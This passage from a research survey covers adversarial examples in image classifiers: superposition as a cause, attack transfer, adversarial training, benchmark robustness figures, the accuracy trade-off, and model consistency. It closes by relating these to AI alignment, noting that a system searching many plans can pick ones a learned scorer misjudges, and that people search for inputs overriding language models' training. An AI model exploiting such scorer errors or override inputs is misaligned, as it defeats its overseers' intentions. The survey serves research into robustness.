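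If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, the best L2 perturbation for raising class t above class s is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

When directions overlap, this also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the direction given by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so the match mostly confirms that PGD follows the gradient.

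The effect of compression on robust accuracy is more informative:

| Hidden dimensions (m) | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The larger number of possible wrong answers is unlikely to fully explain why networks with more classes are easier to fool. In the table, robust accuracy is 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions but only 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that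 class.

The same model could explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best perturbation stays the same. Two networks with different weights can therefore have the same weaknesses if their features are arranged the same way relative to one another. This arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together in the data. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on independent features, the arrangements varied from one network to the next and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features came in pairs that occurred together, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

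Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, another type of image network, on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed a network's classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between such side effects and the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100.

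The high figure for two units is partly unavoidable, since ten class scores calculated from two numbers cannot change independently. The two-unit network also performed poorly, with a standard accuracy of 58.7% against 89.3% with ten units. The correlations measure what else an attack changes, not how easy the attack is. Attacks on the ten-unit network still succeeded, but the overlaps predicted little about them, so interference between class directions is probably not that network's main weakness.

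A layer can become crowded even if it is wide. In vision transformers with 384 units and no narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues had suggested weight decay as a remedy because it shrinks leftover random weights that point off the data manifold. Weight decay could therefore remove one source of fragility in a network while adding to another.

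Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary, and earlier results suggest that it isn't. The logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues had no hidden layer in which features could be crowded, yet their attack made it misclassify almost every digit.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis did not establish why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that it makes a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi tested this on the same toy model with 100 features, multiplying the strengths of 30 features by 6.0 to make them "robust" and the strengths of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them "non-robust". At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model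 dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, an ordinarily trained model dropped none.

The experiment's design made this perfect match likely. Elimadi chose the 30-fold difference in strength, so a typical robust feature contributes about 900 times as much to the squared error as a typical non-robust one. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input's length. At a sparsity of 0.9, that is roughly 0.9, more than four times the highest strength a non-robust feature can have. The attacker could therefore overwrite any of the 70 non-robust features, and keeping them would have done little to improve the model.

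The features also differ from what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which predict a label until a perturbation reverses the correlation. The toy model has no labels and only reconstructs its input, a difference Elimadi acknowledges. Elimadi chose sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90 because adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features there than normally trained ones. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of model dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept them all. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but not that it does so in networks trained on photographs.

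### Features from the data, interference from the model

Superposition could reconcile the view that adversarial examples come from the data with the view that they come from the trained model. The features are real patterns in the data, but they interfere with each other because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to how it is distributed in the data, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features' directions overlap with its own.

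This would explain why only some adversarial examples transfer between networks. Correlations in the data lead networks to arrange features in similar ways, so attacks that exploit shared overlaps transfer. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network, could exploit overlaps found only in that network. Networks trained by different methods might arrange the same features differently, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly between them.

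The wrong-label experiment is harder to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from adversarial perturbations because they contain combinations of useful features. But suppose a network's direction for "frog" happens to overlap with its directions for wheels and windows. An attack might then add faint traces of wheels and windows to a picture of a dog that is then labeled "frog". A new network that learned to associate wheels and windows with frogs would do badly on real cars.

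The explanation works better if the perturbation also contains some of the frog feature. In the earlier example with 100 overlapping features, the best L2 attack has half of its squared length along the target feature and half along the others. A new network could learn something true from the target-feature half, but the other half would mislead it unless its own features overlapped in the same way. Running the wrong-label experiment on a toy model with known overlaps would show how much each half contributes.

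### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They used a sparse autoencoder to calculate each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activity, then computed the number of effective features as

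F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in small networks that distinguished two classes of digits or clothing, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to add features than narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop some.

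This seems to contradict the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis, but their networks had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a harder task on which Bereska and colleagues would expect networks to lose features. The two groups also measured different things, and neither measured overlap directly. Added features might do little harm if they are arranged well, as the antipodal pairs in the toy model suggest, so interference could still matter. But if robustness can come with either more superposition or less, the amount of superposition is a poor guide to vulnerability, and the theory needs an account of which overlaps are dangerous.

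### Width and depth

Critics have also argued that superposition wrongly predicts how a network's shape affects its robustness. To carry the same amount of information, a narrow layer must pack it more tightly than a wide one, so deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones of similar size. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that deep, narrow networks were instead more robust for the same amount of computation.

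Defenders of the superposition account reply that it makes no such prediction, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons could have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. The critics answer that crowding happens within each layer, so the relevant quantity is the information per neuron in a layer.

Both arguments depend on the networks representing the same features, but a narrow layer may represent fewer. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing the last stage of adversarially trained networks could make them more robust, while narrowing either of the first two stages made them less robust. A narrow last stage may force a network to drop fragile features, but the experiment did not measure features. The evidence on shape is also weaker than the objection implies,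 since *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width across all the networks it compared. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the overlaps in networks of different shapes instead of inferring them from the number of units.

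## What adversarial examples show about reliability

People mean different things when they call a model reliable. They may mean that it is right about most of the inputs it normally receives. Standard accuracy measures this. They may mean that small, irrelevant changes to an input never make it wrong. Robust accuracy measures this for one kind of change. Or they may mean that its confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. If a model is well calibrated, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

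### A model that is accurate, calibrated and fragile

Suppose every input belongs to class 1 or class −1 and consists of one clear value and 2,500 faint ones. The clear value is 1 or −1, and it matches the class for 95% of inputs. Each faint value averages 0.06 in class 1 and −0.06 in class −1, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single faint value is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 2,500 averages 150 in class 1 and −150 in class −1, with a standard deviation of only 50.

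A model that chooses the class by the sign of this sum has a standard accuracy of 99.87%. If it calculates its confidence correctly from the sum, it is also perfectly calibrated, and it gives the right class of a typical input a probability above 0.9999999. If an attacker then moves each faint value by 0.12 towards the wrong class, about an eighth of the noise already there, the sum shifts by 300 and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The model is as confident as before, because the altered sums have the same distribution as natural sums from the other class. Calibration, like standard accuracy, is an average over the test inputs, so it guarantees nothing about inputs chosen to cause errors.

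Real networks behave in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network was highly confident about its adversarial examples. Adversarially trained networks can also be confidently wrong. On the pictures that Reznik and colleagues display from their study, pairs of these networks disagreed about which of two classes was correct, and they gave their opposing answers an average probability of 0.99, counting only those two classes. So whenever people agreed about one of these pictures, at least one network confidently disagreed with them.

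Calibration can fail without an attacker if the questions are hard enough. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested the leading language models of early 2025 on expert-level questions, and they got most of them wrong. Every model had a root-mean-square calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy) above 70%.

### How robust the best models are

The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* lists from the RobustBench leaderboard has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under 50 steps of PGD was 78.21%, so AutoAttack found errors that PGD missed. The network uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small variations in a network's internal values after training.

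On ImageNet, the usual limit on the perturbation is half as large. The strongest network in Reznik and colleagues' study correctly classified 62.3% of 1,000 sampled photographs under AutoAttack and 79.7% without an attack. Training on far more images has produced higher accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images, reached 71.0%, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%.

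In 2024 the CIFAR-10 record was only about 71%, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, then fitted the results with a formula:

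loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The fit showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With a better balance between network size and data, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by about one point, and a larger one set a new record of 73.71%.

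The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

To see what might cause the ceiling, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network had misclassified. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the misclassified pictures no longer fitted their original labels. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a fairly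 clear picture of another class. Excluding the 727 pictures would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The agreement between the two ceilings is suggestive, but the evidence for each is weak. One comes from extrapolating to hundreds of millions of times the computation of the record network, and the other relies on three labellers who knew the purpose of the study. The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 pictures even before the attack, so some may have been hard for people too. The 90% figure also does not measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network.

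### What a robust accuracy figure can miss

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates whether an error exists within the perturbation budget from whether a particular attack can reach it. When an attack fails, there may be no error, or the attack may have missed one. Measurements of how the attack progresses are not enough to tell these cases apart. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss and gradients at each step of PGD on small networks that classify clothing, and they looked similar for networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

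A network can also do well under one norm and badly under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. So users who can't predict what kind of change an attacker will make should expect less protection than the leaderboard figure suggests.

The test pictures may be less independent of the training data than they seem. Many leading networks train on huge numbers of synthetic pictures, and Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that close similarity between these pictures and the benchmark's test pictures may inflate scores.

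Robust accuracy measures performance only on natural pictures and points very close to them. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures outside this region that people still labelled consistently. Robust training does not directly train a network to classify such pictures.

### When a model should have changed its answer

A model can also fail by being too stable, keeping its old answer when a change to the input alters the true label. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Florian Tramèr and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance.

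Training a network to resist large perturbations can make it ignore features that determine the correct class. Suppose that a picture's true class depends on whether it contains a faint mark with a brightness of 0.3, and that the background colour also matches the class in 98% of pictures. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can fade the mark but not remove it, so a robust network can still use it. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can erase the mark or add one, so a network trained against this attacker has to ignore the mark and rely on the background. The network then gives the same answer when someone erases the mark from a picture, even though the correct class has changed.

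The usual test would give this network a robust accuracy of 98%, because the test compares every answer with the original picture's label. A network that used the mark correctly would score zero, since the attacker could always change the network's answer by changing the mark. The model with the higher score can therefore be the worse one when the attacker is allowed to make changes large enough to alter the true label.

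In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that people read them differently, using changes small enough that some networks provably kept their answers. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that attacks start to change the class people see at the standard CIFAR-10 limit on the size of changes. When an attack turns a picture into a convincing example of another class, a network can gain robust accuracy on it only by disagreeing with most people. Errors on such pictures are excusable in much the same way as the mistakes near the true class boundary that Kindermans and Staats studied. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing these pictures from the test and designing attacks that preserve the true label.

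### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

*VanillaBench* compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design to measure how much adversarial training reduces standard accuracy.

| Data and budget | Average standard accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average difference in standard accuracy from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
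| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The comparison is rough because about half of the networks had no exact counterpart with a published accuracy. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the data itself can make this trade-off unavoidable. Their argument uses data like the example with 2,500 faint values. The attack makes the faint values of class 1 look exactly like those of class −1. An attacked input from class 1 whose clear value is 1 then looks like a natural member of class −1 whose clear value is misleading. Inputs with misleading clear values make up 5% of the natural data, so any model with a standard accuracy of 99% can get at most a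 fifth of them wrong. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same, and a full calculation limits its robust accuracy to 19%. A model that uses only the clear value has an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that common image collections don't have this structure. They found that pictures from different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart. As in Pal and colleagues' existence proof, a classifier can then be both accurate and robust on these pictures, for instance by giving every input the label of the nearest picture. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

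Both arguments are sound for the data they describe. Yang and colleagues' measurements give good reason to doubt that classifying photographs requires a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but they don't show how to find a classifier that has both. Labelling a photograph by its nearest picture works only if the classifier has the right pictures to compare it with, and for new photographs it has only the training set. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments on letters, extra training data made up for the lost accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

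How much standard accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the perturbation budget and the type of network. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training on ImageNet with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 raised the standard accuracy of transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, but lowered that of convolutional networks. At the usual budgets, someone choosing an adversarially trained model today should expect to lose some accuracy, though nobody has proved that the loss is unavoidable for photographs.

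### Whether tiny worst-case changes matter

Critics argue that researchers have paid too much attention to a rare and artificial failure, because no camera produces a worst-case perturbation by chance. A published comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues develops this objection by treating adversarial examples as one case of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Models learn superficial patterns that predict labels in the training data, and they fail when an attacker, the weather or a new camera changes those patterns.

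The comment cites an experiment on ImageNet photographs with everything but the finest detail filtered out. The filtered images look plain grey to people, yet networks classified 50% of them correctly. The comment also reports that adversarial training makes networks more robust to changes in medium and fine detail but less robust to changes in coarse patterns. On foggy pictures, for example, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. The comment concludes that robustness to small perturbations has little to do with security or real-world reliability, and that researchers should build harder and more varied tests.

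Engstrom and colleagues agreed that models should withstand many more kinds of change, but replied that their aim was to find out whether networks rely on patterns that people cannot perceive, and that other examples of such patterns would support their case. RobustBench defends the narrow test partly by listing uses of robust networks in security, interpretability and training for new tasks. Bartoldson and colleagues add that if nobody can make a classifier robust to such simple changes on a small dataset like CIFAR-10, larger systems may be even harder to protect.

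The two kinds of failure are connected, as Ford and colleagues showed by using errors in random noise to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 image models on random perturbations, masked areas, altered objects, common corruptions and changes of style. Robustness rose steadily with each tenfold increase in data or model size. None of these tests uses the model's gradients to search for the worst case, and nearly every network without adversarial training still fails under AutoAttack.

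How much the worst case matters depends on whether anything is searching for it. A program that sorts holiday photographs will process foggy pictures far more often than adversarial ones, so its users should care more about tests with bad weather and poor cameras. But attackers keep changing malware files until one gets past a detector, and people search for inputs that override a language model's training. For such systems, a low average error rate gives little assurance of reliability if attackers can easily find the remaining errors.

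### How consistent today's models are

Today's general-purpose models are also less dependable than their average accuracy suggests, even on easy questions that nobody has adversarially perturbed. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models, then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a group.

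| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 tries counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual figure is much higher because it tends to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

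People wrote the variants by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and the correct answer could change too. They used no perturbation budget or gradient search, so the variants are not adversarial perturbations. Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one of seven earlier models had failed, so the questions are harder for models than a random selection would be. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting the questions.

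Still, some of the results resemble those for adversarial examples. Getting one question wrong only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its group, so the models usually had the necessary ability but didn't apply it every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the detail that had changed, which is close to excessive invariance.

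People also made mistakes. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the variants or repeat the questions, so nobody knows how people would score on the stricter measure.

The models warned users of only some of their mistakes, and some models did so more often than others. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With a second AI judge, the rates were lower but the order was the same. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show which models' doubts are the most informative.

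### The analogy with AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for it. They argue that an image classifier has to behave well over an enormous space of possible pictures, and that researchers have failed to achieve this in more than a decade. A general AI system has to behave well over an even larger space of pictures and text, so aligning it may be harder still. This argument assumes that the failures in the two spaces are alike, but it does not depend on the group's disputed measurements of perceptual manifolds.

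The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how a search can find a learned function's mistakes without a hostile attacker. Suppose the function scores plans by how good they are, and is badly wrong about one plan in a million. Someone who checks 1,000 ordinary plans with it will almost certainly never see an error. But a system that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about 1,000 misjudged plans, and if any of these scores higher than every sound plan, the system will choose it.

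The essay relates this to a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

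*Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively favours Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They adversarially trained ImageNet networks and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30 in L2 distance. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The perturbations changed people's judgements as well as the networks' answers, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. People therefore seem to share some of the networks' remaining weaknesses.

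Bartoldson and colleagues' results also partly fit Christiano's prediction. Robustness improved predictably with model size and data, and people made some of the remaining errors too. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on small pictures from ten classes would take far more compute than is practical with their methods. Reznik and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. They searched for pictures that two robust networks would classify differently. The search used only the networks' outputs and no gradients, yet it succeeded for every pair of networks and classes they tried. A search that could leave the small region covered by adversarial training thus easily found mistakes.

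Readers of the essay raised a further difficulty with applying adversarial training to plans that affect the world. The training needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for every altered input. For photographs, researchers assume that any change within the limit leaves the correct label the same, though even this is sometimes false. Plans have no comparable measure of distance, and people labeling unusual plans may make mistakes.

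Another reader objected that an image classifier only perceives and cannot reflect on its answers or correct them. People handle unfamiliar situations partly by reasoning, experimenting and talking to one another, and an AI system that did the same might catch errors that a classifier cannot. Kelly and colleagues' results give this objection mixed support. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of question groups it got entirely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.
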